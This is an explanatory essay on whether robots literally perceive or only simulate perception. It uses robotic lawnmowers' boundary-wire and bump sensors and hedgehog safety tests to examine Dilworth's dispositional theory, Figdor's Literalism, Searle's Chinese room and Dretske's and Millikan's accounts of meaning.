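# Can Robots Perceive, or Do They Only Simulate Perception?

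## What does a robotic lawnmower do when it senses its surroundings?

Whether robots can perceive is a question in the philosophy of mind and perception. Engineers routinely use the word "perception" for the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into information for steering it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is perception in the sense in which a dog perceives a cat. Some hold that a machine of the right design perceives in exactly that sense, while others hold that it only simulates perceiving, much as a flight simulator simulates flying. Some also object that attributing experience, the felt side of seeing or touching, to a machine mistakes what kind of thing a machine is.

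The robotic lawnmower is a convenient test case because its makers publish how it works, down to the centimetre, and because it turns back at the edge of the lawn, which looks like noticing. It senses its surroundings if "sensing" means only that a sensor's state changes with some feature of the surroundings and that the machine passes the change on. In this neutral sense, a thermostat senses too.

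### The wire at the edge of the lawn

The common type of robotic mower relies on its owner to identify the edge of the lawn. The owner lays a loop of wire around the grass and connects both ends to the charging station. A signal generator sends short pulses of current through the wire, and each pulse produces a brief magnetic field with opposite polarities inside and outside the loop. *Robotic Working Tool System with a Boundary Wire* (Sjoholm, 2017), a patent application from the Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna, describes how a mower can use this difference.

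The mower carries at least one sensor for the wire's magnetic field, typically a coil. A changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the coil, and the sign of the voltage depends on the field's direction. The coil might, for example, give a positive spike on the lawn and a negative one beyond the wire, so a flip in sign shows that the coil has crossed. If the controller has the timing of the pulses, it can also determine which side the coil is on without a crossing, by comparing the coil's polarity with the polarity expected inside the loop at that moment. Sjoholm wants this for safety, because it prevents anyone from starting the mower outside its area. With two sensors, the controller can compare their readings to find the mower's alignment with the wire, and the mower can then follow the wire back to its charger.

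A rule in the software turns these readings into movement. According to Husqvarna's March 2026 operator's manual for the Automower 305, 310 Mark II and 315 Mark II, the front of the mower passes the wire by a set distance (32 cm by default, adjustable from 25 to 40 cm), then the mower backs up and heads in a new direction. Its overall path is random.

According to Honda's manual, the HRM300 has three area sensors. When one of them goes beyond the wire and the mower reaches its set overlap, the mower stops, reverses and rotates until all three sensors give an inside reading. If all three give an outside reading, or the signal is lost, the blade and wheel motors stop and the display shows a message.

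The same sensor reading can produce different movements. When the Automower's battery runs low, Husqvarna's factory setting has the mower keep moving irregularly for three minutes unless it picks up the charging station's signal first. After three minutes, it will also follow a guide wire, a separate cable that leads to the station, if it meets one. After eleven minutes, it will also follow the boundary wire, which it turns back from while mowing.

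The mower finds the edge of the lawn from the signal in a boundary wire, without detecting grass. Husqvarna's support page *Outside work area* lists, among the causes of that error message, a boundary wire connected to the wrong pin of the charging station. The signal is then "outside-in", and the mower shows the message even in the middle of the lawn. If the wire were laid correctly around a patch of gravel, the mower would presumably turn at the edge of the gravel. The manual adds that metal fences, reinforcement steel and buried cables can disturb the signal, and that a neighbour's installation can cause confusion if its signal is very similar.

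Some of the Automower's other functions respond to the lawn or the weather. It can switch to cutting in a spiral where the grass is longer. Its frost guard keeps it from starting to cut below 5°C, but the sensor is inside the chassis, and Husqvarna warns that the temperature there can differ from the outside air temperature.

### Bumps, lifts and slopes

The common mower detects obstacles inside the wire by bumping into them. On AL-KO's Robolinho, a collision pushes the top part of the deck slightly out of place, which triggers a sensor. In an older manual, Husqvarna describes collision sensors next to the rear wheels, where the body attaches to the frame. After a collision, that mower stops, backs up, turns left or right, and goes forward again, whatever it has hit. A tree trunk and a heavy garden chair produce the same kind of reading and the same kind of turn.

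Lift and tilt sensors mostly protect people from the blades. The older Husqvarna has a lift sensor under its nose. If someone raises the body while the mower is running, the blade motor shuts down, and the mower tries to restart about 20 seconds after it is back in its normal position. On AL-KO's Robolinho, a lift stops the drive as well as the blades, and the mower stays off until someone deals with the cause and acknowledges the message. The Robolinho also uses tilt to steer, changing direction when it reaches a slope of 24 degrees, much as it would at a wall.

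### Cameras and hedgehogs

Newer mowers can work without a boundary wire. Some compare their satellite position with a stored outline of the lawn. Others carry a camera, or a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. In mowers with a camera, software trained on labelled photographs can sort parts of the image into categories such as grass, person or animal. The mower can then follow rules based on those categories, such as driving over grass but keeping well away from animals. A bump sensor can't support such rules because it gives the same output for every solid object.

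Hedgehogs are a hard test for both designs because they are small, low and active at night, when some owners leave their mowers running. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, sent 18 mower models towards dead hedgehogs from Danish rehabilitation centres. Each mower made 12 runs, covering four hedgehog weight classes in three postures, for a total of 216. A run scored 0 if the mower turned away without contact, 1 or 2 if it nudged or flipped the body and then turned, 3 if it drove onto the body without breaking the skin, and 4 if the blades caused injury.

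Every mower that responded to a hedgehog had to touch it first, including the models with camera vision and ultrasonic sensors. None responded to juveniles under 200 g, some of which were small enough to pass under the blades without a mark.

In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models, this time with six hedgehog postures. One mower turned away before contact, but when the team repeated the run, the result was a 3. They suspect that the mower had first responded to something larger in the background, perhaps the camera filming the test. The hedgehog's height predicted injury better than its weight or circumference. Risk rose with height up to about 7 cm and then fell, which fits a machine that works by touch, because a tall body pushes against the housing while a lower one can end up underneath it.

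These results are too limited to judge camera mowers in general. The camera models date from 2020, and none of the mowers in the 2023 tests had camera vision. In *Hedgehog safety test developed for robotic lawnmowers*, a University of Oxford news item about the later work, Rasmussen says camera recognition could eventually let mowers detect hedgehogs at a distance. Her team has also proposed a standard test using hedgehog dummies in two sizes, with 60 runs for each, though the dummies were still in development when the paper came out.

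In these studies, the researchers counted a hedgehog as detected only when the mower turned away without driving onto its body. By this definition, a mower that ran up onto the hedgehog and then backed off had failed to detect it. A mower would also fail if its software labelled the animal correctly but its control rule ignored the label.

### Sensing, perceiving and experiencing

Suppose a wire-guided mower reaches the boundary, backs up and turns. One can ask separately whether it senses, perceives or experiences anything in doing so.

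It is easy to show that the mower senses. The coil's voltage changes sign as the mower crosses the wire, and the controller receives the change. Sensing requires no more than that, and no one in the dispute needs to deny that the mower does it.

Perception also requires being in touch, through the senses, with things in the surroundings, such as a wall or a person, and not just with the signals they produce. A woman who looks at the edge of her lawn sees the edge, not the pattern of light on her retina. It is hard to say what the mower would perceive in this sense. The edge seems wrong, since the mower turns at the wire even where there is no lawn. The wire is a better candidate, but a sceptic can reply that the mower only detects a change of polarity and follows a rule for responding to it. The philosopher Tyler Burge uses the term "sensory registration" for states that carry usable information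 without representing a thing in the world.

The same doubt applies to the bump sensor. A mower that bumps into a hedgehog and turns away has responded to the hedgehog, but it might well also have turned away from a football of the same height and weight.

Experience is a separate matter, and its usual definition comes from Thomas Nagel's essay *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). For Nagel, an organism has conscious mental states exactly when there is "something it is like for the organism" to be that organism. People who have stubbed a toe or smelled cut grass know what it is like. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. For the mower, the question is whether hitting the tree is like anything for the machine, or whether its body shifts, a switch closes and the motors reverse without the machine feeling anything.

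If Nagel is right, an engineer with the Automower's full circuit diagram could settle every question about its sensing and still not know whether it experiences anything. Nagel argued that experience can't be analyzed in terms of functional states, which are defined by what they do in a system, because one could ascribe the same states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He also found it very difficult to say in general what counts as evidence of experience, and he was unsure whether the simpler organisms have it.

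Nagel called what he was describing "the subjective character of experience". "Subjectivity" also has weaker uses. One could say that a mower has a point of view merely because its sensors are in a particular place and detect only what reaches them there, but this sense of the word implies nothing about feeling.

### The claims in dispute

The first claim is that robots literally perceive, meaning that "perceives" or "sees" can be true of a robot in the ordinary sense of the word. This differs from the shorthand people often use for machines, as when a driver says that the car refuses to start, or when Husqvarna's manual describes a mower that "finds it hard to distinguish" one installation's signal from another's. The claim need not cover every robot. A defender might concede that the wire-guided mower only registers signals, and reserve "perceives" for a machine that picks out a child on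 the lawn and keeps clear of her as she moves.

The opposing view is that robots only simulate perception. To simulate a process is to model or imitate it, while to instantiate it is to be a real case of it. A flight simulator, for example, can model a landing in every detail without anything landing. Someone who takes this view of the mower can accept the whole account of its coils, cameras and control rules, and agree that it avoids what it should, but still deny that any of this is a real case of perceiving. They think the sentence "the mower perceives the child" makes sense but is false.

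The charge of a category mistake concerns experience. A category mistake is a grammatical sentence that is odd because it applies a predicate to the wrong kind of thing, such as "The number two is blue." Those who bring the charge say that "the mower felt the bump" makes the same mistake. If they are right, studying the mower's sensors more closely would be as irrelevant as inspecting the number two to find out its colour. Someone who merely thinks the sentence is false, however, might change her mind after learning more about the machine.

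The claim that a robot literally perceives contradicts the claim that it only simulates perceiving, as long as both use "perceive" in the same sense. But either claim is compatible with denying that the robot has experience. For example, someone could say that a camera mower perceives a child running across the lawn, but that there is nothing it is like for the mower when this happens. She would mean that the mower is in sensory contact with the child and that this contact doesn't feel like anything. Her view is contradictory only if we add the premise that whatever perceives also has experience. Without that premise, she could even agree that applying the word "experience" to a mower is a category mistake, and still hold that "perceive" applies. The premise is about perception in general, so evidence about people and animals bears on it at least as much as a mower's behavior does.

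## What is the case for saying that a robot literally perceives?

One way to argue that robots perceive is to work out what perception is in animals and then check whether any machine has it. The philosopher John Dilworth took this approach in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception* (2006). He wanted a single account, stated entirely in terms of causes and effects, that would cover earthworms and furnaces as well as people. He began by asking how perception is useful to an animal.

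### From predators to a definition

Suppose an animal has no senses. A predator can affect it only by direct contact, usually by eating it. If the animal has an eye, light from a distant predator can affect the eye, which can set the animal running before the predator arrives. In Dilworth's view, sense organs became common because they allow a much wider range of interactions with predators and food than direct contact does, and some of those interactions keep the animal alive.

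The chain of causes ends where it started. The predator affects the prey's eye, the prey flees, and the predator goes without a meal. The last step can also wait. A predator that spots its prey on the horizon can't eat it yet, but it is now ready to do so once it gets close enough. Philosophers call this kind of readiness a disposition. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and it has this disposition even on a planet with no water. Dilworth arrives at this definition:

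Z perceives X exactly when X causes a sense organ of Z to cause Z to acquire a disposition toward X.

Dilworth calls the theory "reflexive" because the disposition is directed back at the thing that caused it. It can be a disposition to avoid that thing. *The Reflexive Theory of Perception* (2005) gives the example of a driver who swerves to miss an oncoming vehicle. The important part of her perceiving the vehicle may be just that she acquires a disposition to swerve, which she acts on at once.

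Evolution motivates Dilworth's definition of perception but isn't part of it, so under it a robot's history doesn't affect whether it perceives. Some philosophers hold instead that a state can represent the world only if it has a function that natural selection gave it. On their view, no robot could perceive, however it behaved.

### Leaving out information and computation

Most people think of perceiving as taking in information, but Dilworth thinks nobody has explained in purely causal terms what this information is. In *Naturalized Perception Without Information* (2004), he imagines a world without perceivers, where physical things affect one another and a scientist would explain nothing more by adding that they carry information. He then adds one animal. Light now strikes its retina, but this is the same kind of event as light striking a similar surface that belongs to no animal, so he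 sees no point at which information could have entered the world.

Dilworth's reason for avoiding computation is more tactical. John Searle and other philosophers deny that computation alone could give a machine's states the kind of meaning that human perceptions have, and Dilworth wanted a theory that didn't depend on whether they are right.

Dilworth also argues from the evidence we use to judge whether an animal has perceived something. If an animal turns its head toward a nearby predator but then does nothing about it, he says we should conclude that it didn't perceive the predator, even if information about the predator reached it. If the animal flees, we can conclude that it did perceive the predator, and again we needn't mention information. This argument is weaker than he thinks. Behavior could be our only evidence of perception without perception being a readiness to behave, just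 as a fever may be the only sign of an infection without being the infection. Someone who thinks perception involves information can also explain why the animal fled, by saying that it had information that a predator was near.

Dilworth's better argument starts from the problem of causal chains. When a woman looks at a red cup, light travels from the cup to her retina, and signals travel from her retina to her brain. The light, the retinal pattern and the signals all vary with the color of the cup, so a theory that considers only inputs has trouble explaining why she sees the cup and not the light on her retina. Dilworth, in *A Naturalistic, Reflexive Dispositional Approach to Perception* (2005), answers that she acquires dispositions toward the cup, such as a readiness to pick it up, and none toward her retina. If he is right, what a machine does with a signal can connect it perceptually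 to the thing that produced the signal.

### Cameras, galleries and cars

Dilworth tries the definition on several machines. A closed-circuit television system that only records a street for someone to watch later doesn't perceive anything, because it acquires no disposition toward what it films. The operator who watches the tape does perceive the street, with the camera as an extension of her eyes. If the system also has equipment that reads the number plates of speeding cars, looks up each owner's address and posts a fine, Dilworth says that it perceives the speeding car.

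His most persuasive example is an art gallery's security system that detects an intruder at night and closes steel shutters to trap him until the police come. If the system had only filmed him, it would have sensed him without perceiving him.

The number-plate camera is a weaker example than the gallery. The definition requires the cause and the target of the disposition to be the same thing, but the camera responds to a car and the fine goes to the owner, who may not have been driving. One could reply that fining the owner is a way of responding to the car, but it would then be hard to say which consequences of a sensor reading don't count.

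According to Dilworth, an ordinary car with an oil gauge doesn't perceive its low oil level, because the driver has to act on the reading. A robotic car that drove itself to a garage and refilled its own oil would perceive it. But if the garage's equipment read the car's sensors and added the oil, the equipment, not the car, would perceive the low level, even though the sensors are in the car.

He also imagines a version of the gallery in which the microphone only triggers a noise-cancelling device. A burglar's footsteps could produce the same signal in the microphone as before, but the system would now perceive the sound, not the burglar.

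A theory of perception should also allow for mistakes. Dilworth imagines the gallery becoming so sensitive that a buzzing fly closes the shutters, and he says it has misperceived the fly as an intruder. If the microphone is working properly, the fault lies in what the system does with its signals. But one could equally say that the gallery has correctly perceived a fly and is now disposed to lock flies in. People call this a mistake because the owner wanted to catch burglars, and it isn't clear how a definition that mentions only causes and dispositions can account for the owner's wishes.

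Two objections concern perceivers who do nothing. A paralyzed person can see, and Dilworth agrees, because she can acquire dispositions that her paralysis keeps her from acting on, just as salt on a waterless planet is still soluble. Distant stars are a harder case, because people look at them without apparently becoming ready to do anything about them. Dilworth replies that stargazers do acquire such dispositions, though an observer may never notice them, and that much of the point of looking at distant things lies in other dispositions acquired along with these, such as wanting to know how far away some mountains are. But the more hidden dispositions he allows, the harder it is to be sure that the passive camera system has none. It will show the burglar's face to anyone who presses play, and if that isn't a disposition toward the burglar, it is unclear what disposition a stargazer has toward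 a star.

### What the mower would perceive

The wire-guided mower's coil seems to be a sense organ as Dilworth uses the term. When the voltage changes sign, the mower becomes ready to back up and turn. Dilworth usually describes a response as affecting its object, as when fleeing leaves a predator hungry, and the mower's response has no real effect on the wire. But in one of his own examples, the Earth's magnetic field turns a compass needle, which causes an airplane to fly north. He counts the needle as part of the plane's senses, although the plane doesn't change the field. If the plane perceives something, the mower probably does too.

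It is less clear what the mower perceives. It turns away from the wire, but it also turns away from a region where the magnetic field is reversed, and when it follows the wire home, it also follows the field. The wire and its field both fit the definition, and Dilworth's appeal to dispositions gives no reason to pick one over the other. The edge of the lawn is a worse candidate because the mower would turn at the wire with or without a lawn. That is so even if the edge caused the owner to lay the wire there, and even though Dilworth sets no limit on how long the chain of causes may be.

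The bump sensor is a clearer case. Dilworth denies that a billiard ball perceives anything when something hits it and it changes direction, so he requires the sense organ to be a "functionally distinctive" part, one that works differently from the machine as a whole. The ball has no such part. In the mower, the sensor produces a signal and the whole machine reverses, so on his account a mower that bumps into a tree and backs away has perceived the tree.

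The mower would also have perceived a hedgehog, even if it would have turned away from a football in the same way. Dilworth compares it to a man who is ready to marry anyone with certain qualities. He marries Janice because she is the first person he meets who has them, and his disposition was directed at her even though someone else could have triggered it. Likewise, a mower that is ready to turn away from any solid object can turn away from this particular hedgehog, and so perceive it without perceiving it as a hedgehog.

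Dilworth's test can also give a different result from the test used in the Danish hedgehog studies. If a mower drove onto a hedgehog and then backed off because the hedgehog's body had set off a sensor, the mower did perceive the hedgehog by his definition, though too late to avoid it.

A camera mower perceives an animal if the camera's image leads the software to label it and the label makes the mower steer away. If the label has no effect on what the mower is ready to do, the mower doesn't perceive the animal, and neither does the passive camera system. A mower with jammed wheels can still perceive, just as a paralyzed person can. But suppose the owner has switched off animal avoidance while the software keeps labeling hedgehogs. The mower may still have a disposition to avoid them that takes effect only when the setting is on, or it may have lost the disposition. Whether it perceives the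 hedgehogs depends on which is true, and Dilworth gives no rule for deciding.

### Psychological words beyond humans

In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues against restricting the literal use of psychological words to people. Her argument answers a skeptic who might object that Dilworth has defined a useful notion but that anything other than a person "perceives" only figuratively. Biologists now write that fruit flies decide and neurons have preferences. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post introducing the book, Figdor says that these words refer to the same capacities in flies and neurons as in humans. She calls this view Literalism and compares the change to the one that followed the periodic table, when chemistry replaced appearances in determining what counts as a given substance.

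*Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) reconstructs Figdor's main argument. Scientists sometimes explain human behavior with a mathematical model whose terms they interpret as psychological. The drift-diffusion model, for example, describes a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, and it predicts how fast and how accurately people choose. The model also fits the behavior of fruit flies. Figdor concludes that if "decision" names a real process in humans, it names the same process in the flies. She thinks those who call the wider use nonsense, metaphor or a separate technical sense have simply assumed that humans set the standard.

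Perception is the easiest case for Figdor, because most people already accept that other animals really see. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she mentions the mantis shrimp, whose vision is unlike ours but not an inferior version of it. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she says that current evidence supports applying psychological words only to living things, but that advances in AI may well change this.

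Literalism helps the case for robots only a little, because it is a view about how to interpret sentences, and Figdor says explicitly that a sentence can be literal and false. If she is right, we can't dismiss "the mower sees the hedgehog" just because a mower isn't human, but we still have to show that it is true.

Her argument from models has also met resistance. García Rodríguez objects that the fit between model and fly shows which decision process is going on only if we already accept that flies make decisions. The study Figdor relies on, which compared normal flies with mutants, assumed that they do. The objection is even more serious for robots, since an engineer could write the model's equations into a mower's software and get a perfect fit by design. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, argues that Figdor's reading of scientific modeling is controversial and, even if correct,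 wouldn't show that psychological concepts are changing so radically. The review of her book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a possibility that Figdor leaves out: a word might name a neighboring capacity in another species, different from the human one but just as genuine. If a robot's "seeing" were a neighboring capacity too, it would be a mistake to treat every success of animal vision as evidence about cameras.

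### Sensor data and perception

A robot's defender can also agree with the skeptic that sensor data aren't perception, but argue that perception lies in what the robot does with the data. Some engineers already describe perception this way. According to Middlesex University's robotics lecture notes, *Perception*, a robot has to make sense of its surroundings for its own tasks, not just view or touch them. A robot that assembles lawnmowers, for example, may only need to find the right bolts.

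Guillermin and Georgeon (2022) take the idea much further in *Artificial Interactionism*. They criticize what they call the isolated perception paradigm, in which a robot's sensors, perhaps with some processing, deliver finished "percepts" to a separate program that chooses actions. More processing wouldn't solve the problem, because a camera with a built-in neural network still delivers a finished result if the program that chooses actions plays no role in producing it.

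In their alternative, the robot acts first and then receives the result as input. The program might try to touch an object. If nothing is there, the program records that it moved without touching anything, and the mismatch counts as a failure. It then joins pairs of such interactions into sequences, and pairs of sequences into longer ones, and uses what it has learned to choose what to try next. Its perception of its situation is the whole structure it builds this way, including what it expects to be able to do next.

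Guillermin and Georgeon demonstrate this with simulated sharks in a tank. Each shark has a row of 12 pixels for vision, a sense of touch and three swimming movements, whose effects it has to discover. The designers gave positive values to eating, meeting other sharks and approaching things that stand out, and a negative value to bumping into blocks. With experience, a shark learns that it can eat violet tiles but bumps into solid blocks, and starts to seek out the tiles and avoid the blocks. It also keeps track of a tile that has left its field of view.

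This account is more demanding than Dilworth's, though both connect perception with action. The ordinary wire-guided mower would do badly by this standard, because the manufacturer fixed its response to the wire in advance and it never learns about wires by driving around. The sharks do better, but they exist only in a simulation, and their designers supplied the basic interactions, the values and a framework of space and time. The experiment shows that a program can learn without ready-made percepts. Calling the result perception also requires accepting the philosophical and psychological theories that Guillermin and Georgeon draw on, which were mostly about people.

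### Thermostats and automatic doors

The obvious objection to Dilworth's definition is that far too many things meet it. A cold room causes a thermostat to switch on the furnace, which warms the room. An automatic door's sensor responds to an approaching shopper, and the door opens for her. If these machines perceive, perceiving seems to be no great achievement for a robot.

Dilworth accepts that the furnace perceives the temperature, but he can fairly say that his definition still excludes a great deal. A magnet makes an iron bar attract it in return, but the bar doesn't perceive the magnet. Dilworth says that gluing the bar to a piece of wood wouldn't change this, because the iron alone would still produce the response. But if a spaceship used the same iron as a detector to line itself up with a magnet on a space station, the ship would perceive the magnet, because the iron's weak pull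 would control a much stronger movement of the whole ship.

Dilworth's main reply is that simple perception is still perception. The gallery system doesn't believe that it has caught a burglar, and it can't reflect on what it has detected or consider whether to call the police. Dilworth argues that a complete list of these missing abilities would include every reason anyone has for denying that the gallery perceives, and that all of them are abilities other than perception. Figdor's shrimp is a similar biological case, since it can see but can't do most of what people do with what they see.

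The reply works well against the objection that thermostats can't think, but less well against the objection that they lack something perceptual. For example, a thermostat can't distinguish a cold room from a cold draft on its sensor, which looks like a limit on its perceptual contact with the room.

As a compromise for unconvinced readers, Dilworth suggests that there may be two kinds of perception, a low-level reflexive kind that furnaces share with earthworms, and an informational kind that belongs to more sophisticated perceivers such as humans. But this concedes much of what the defender of robots wanted, because a skeptic could grant that the mower has the low-level kind and still deny that it perceives a cat in the sense that a dog does. In his earlier papers, Dilworth argues that human perception is reflexive too. A defender who rests the literal claim on his theory needs something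 like this stronger view, and the stargazer, who sees much that she has no plans to act on, is still a difficult case for it.

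## What does it mean to say that a robot only simulates perception?

A critic can accept that the mower turns at the wire, and even that the wire makes it ready to turn, and still say that it only simulates perception. She could mean at least four things by "simulates". She might mean that a program models the process of perceiving, as a weather model models rain, or that the machine imitates the outward behavior of something that perceives. She might also mean that the process really takes place in the machine but without experience, or that the machine's internal states have meaning only for the people who designed it or use it. Each of these can be true of a machine when the others are false.

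### A mower in a simulator

Engineers often test a robot's control software in a simulated environment before they risk a real machine. A simulated mower drives across a simulated lawn. When it reaches the simulated wire, the program calculates the voltage that a coil would produce there and passes the number to the control software. There is no coil, no magnetic field and no grass, so this mower only simulates sensing a wire. The same is true of the sharks in Guillermin and Georgeon's experiment, which never touched a real tile.

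The best-known use of this idea is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which attacks what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. Searle argued that simulating something doesn't duplicate it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighborhood, or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

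When the mower is on the grass, the same control software gets its numbers from a real coil in a magnetic field, and its output turns real wheels. If the mower still doesn't perceive, the reason isn't that everything happens inside a model.

The critic also has to explain why perception is more like rain than like chess, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but a simulated game of chess is arguably still a game of chess. She could say that perceiving involves contact with actual things, which a program in a simulator doesn't have. That is a good reason, but it doesn't apply to the mower on the grass, which does have that contact.

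### Imitating a perceiver

Suppose an owner removes all the sensors from a mower and programs it to go forward nine metres, turn, go forward six metres and turn again. To a neighbor, this mower seems to notice the edge of the lawn each time it gets there. We can fairly say that it simulates noticing. But if the owner digs a new flowerbed in its path, the mower will drive straight through it. A wire-guided mower will turn in a new place if she moves the wire, so its turning depends on something in the garden rather than only appearing to.

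Imitating something also doesn't rule out doing it. An actor who plays a man looking out of a window usually looks out of the window.

Searle agreed that behavior is evidence of mental states. He thought we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with them if it behaved like a person across a wide range of situations and we knew nothing more about it. We credit dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because their eyes, noses and skin are made of much the same stuff as ours. But Searle said that once we learned that a program accounted for everything the robot did, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy." This follows only if running a program can't produce mental states, and Searle used a thought experiment to argue that it can't.

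### Searle inside the robot

In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

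One response, which Searle calls the robot reply, is that the computer fails to understand because it does not interact with the things its symbols are about. Its defenders say that if we put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and had it walk around and hammer nails, the robot would have genuine understanding and other mental states.

Searle first points out that the reply gives up part of the view he was attacking, because if the machine needs a camera and motors, then the right program isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the robot's limbs move, but he doesn't know this. He only has more symbols to match and more rules for matching them. He doesn't see what is in front of the camera, and he doesn't intend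 to move the robot's arm. Since he is doing everything the computer did, Searle concludes that the robot has no mental states about the world and moves as it does because of its wiring and its program.

A tiny man could do the same job inside a robot mower. Someone hands him cards, each marked with one of two squiggles, and he looks up which squiggle to hand back. He could work there for years without learning that there was a wire or a lawn.

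It is easy to agree that the man perceives nothing, but less clear what this shows about the mower. The man has only taken over the controller's work, and the claim was that the whole machine perceives. Similarly, a woman can see the cup in front of her even though no single cell in her brain sees it.

A similar objection to the original room was that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that if the man memorized the rule book and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This reply doesn't carry over to the robot, because the man can't memorize a camera.

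### What a program can't do for a sensor

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed this point into an argument about transducers, devices that convert one form of energy into another. The eye turns light into nerve signals, and the mower's coil turns a changing magnetic field into a voltage. Searle could take the computer's place because a program is only a set of rules for handling symbols, and anything that follows the rules is running the program. A program can't take a transducer's place in the same way, because it can calculate the voltage that a given light would produce in a camera without turning any light into voltage.

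Harnad thinks this leaves Searle with a dilemma. If Searle receives only the symbols that come out of the camera, he is doing only part of what the robot does, and his ignorance proves nothing about the rest. If he also does the camera's work, he has to take in the light himself, which means he sees.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing and is enough to block Searle's inference from the man to the robot. The second half is weaker. Searle would see if he looked because he has human eyes and a human brain, so his seeing is little evidence about a robot with a camera. Harnad's argument shows that a robot is more than a program, but not that it perceives, since a doorbell also contains a transducer.

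Harnad doesn't claim that transducers bring feeling with them. His blog post *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (Harnad, 2026) discusses an essay in which the writer Ted Chiang argues against the idea that AI is conscious. Relying on a chatbot's summary of the essay, Harnad agrees with Chiang and says Chiang could offer only a negative argument because nobody has explained how or why anything feels. Harnad is as sure that language models don't feel as he is that people do, but he attributes this to empathy, not to an argument. He suggests we would have better grounds for crediting a machine with feeling if it matched us in its inner workings as well as in a lifetime of behavior.

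To say that a robot only simulates perception can mean that the process runs but the robot experiences nothing. Most people would probably say this of the mower when it hits a tree. But someone who means only this is denying that the mower has experience. Whether she is also denying that it perceives depends on whether perception requires experience.

### Meaning on loan

Searle also had an objection that doesn't depend on experience. He thought people were speaking metaphorically when they said that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or a sentence is about something. According to Searle, computers only appear to have intentionality, and the appearance comes entirely from what their programmers and users have in mind.

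Philosophers often put this as a distinction between derived and original meaning. The printed word "lawn" means lawn only because English speakers use it that way, so its meaning is derived. When a woman thinks about her lawn, nobody else has to interpret her thought for it to be about the lawn, so her thought has original meaning if anything does.

The words "Outside work area" on a mower's display have derived meaning. The voltage in the coil is a less obvious case, because its sign depends on the direction of the magnetic field whether or not anyone knows it. That dependence isn't enough to give the voltage a meaning of its own, since tree rings also vary with the age of the tree, and a tree doesn't think about its age. A better test of meaning is whether a state can be mistaken. A mower whose boundary wire is on the wrong pin displays its message in the middle of the lawn, although the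 coil is working and the voltage has the right sign for the field it is in. The message is wrong because the manufacturer intended that sign to stand for "outside". Without the manufacturer and the owner, the mower would just be a machine that stops when a voltage has one sign and keeps going when it has the other.

Fred Dretske, a philosopher known for his work on information, made a related argument in *Machines and the Mental* (1985) and *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986). He distinguished what people do with an instrument from what the instrument does. A man can pay for lunch with a credit card, but the card hasn't paid for anything. Dretske even denied that computers do arithmetic. He said they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have given numerical meanings. In his view, the impulses would be information for the computer only if they were somehow relevant to it.

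Dretske had a reason for denying that machines can even add. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, a paper that disputes his conclusion, quotes his concern that once we credit a machine with any mental ability, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached." The paper finds such arguments ironic. Philosophers traditionally took calculation to be one of the abilities that raise people above the animals, and it is the one that machines most obviously seem to have. Critics now deny that machines have minds on the grounds that they lack emotion and sense perception.

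Dretske's distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that a robot fails to perceive. An instrument also does some of the things people do with it. When an owner cuts her grass with a mower, the mower cuts the grass too, and when a hunter finds a duck with his dog's help, the dog smells the duck. So the critic needs to show that perceiving a wire is more like paying for lunch, which depends on people's conventions, than like cutting grass. The mower's false message supports the critic, because a convention makes it false. The mower's turning at the wire supports the critic less, because the turn depends on the wire and not on how anyone interprets the voltage.

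### Functions without a designer

If some states have original meaning, that meaning must have a source. Dretske and the philosopher Ruth Millikan both looked for that source in a state's history.

Millikan's theory starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of how pumping helped their ancestors. In the same way, a state in a rabbit's brain can have the function of standing for a predator, without anyone deciding that it should, if states like it helped earlier rabbits escape predators. If a passing shadow produces the state, the rabbit has made a mistake.

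Dretske gave a similar role to learning. Suppose a young bird eats a brightly marked butterfly and gets sick. Afterwards, the sight of those markings makes it turn away. A state in the bird's brain indicated the markings all along, and because it did, it now controls what the bird does. On Dretske's account, this gives the state the function of indicating the markings. After that it can be wrong, as when the bird avoids a harmless butterfly with the same markings.

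By this standard, the states of the wire-guided mower, which learns nothing from driving around, have only derived meaning.

The software in a camera mower did learn, in a sense. During training, a procedure adjusted the software's settings until its outputs matched the labels on a set of photographs, and no engineer chose the settings one by one. But people wrote those labels, so a critic can reasonably say that the software's category "hedgehog" is about hedgehogs because the labelers were thinking about hedgehogs.

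The critic's objection is harder to make about a mower that learns in the garden. Suppose a mower gets stuck in mud several times, each time just after its camera picks up a dark, shiny patch. Its software is designed to change whatever led to a failure, so the mower starts to steer around such patches. No engineer gave it a state for mud, but the state that these patches trigger now controls the steering because it occurred along with mud in this mower's own past. On Dretske's account, that state seems to have acquired the function of indicating mud. It can also be mistaken, as when the mower avoids a wet paving stone.

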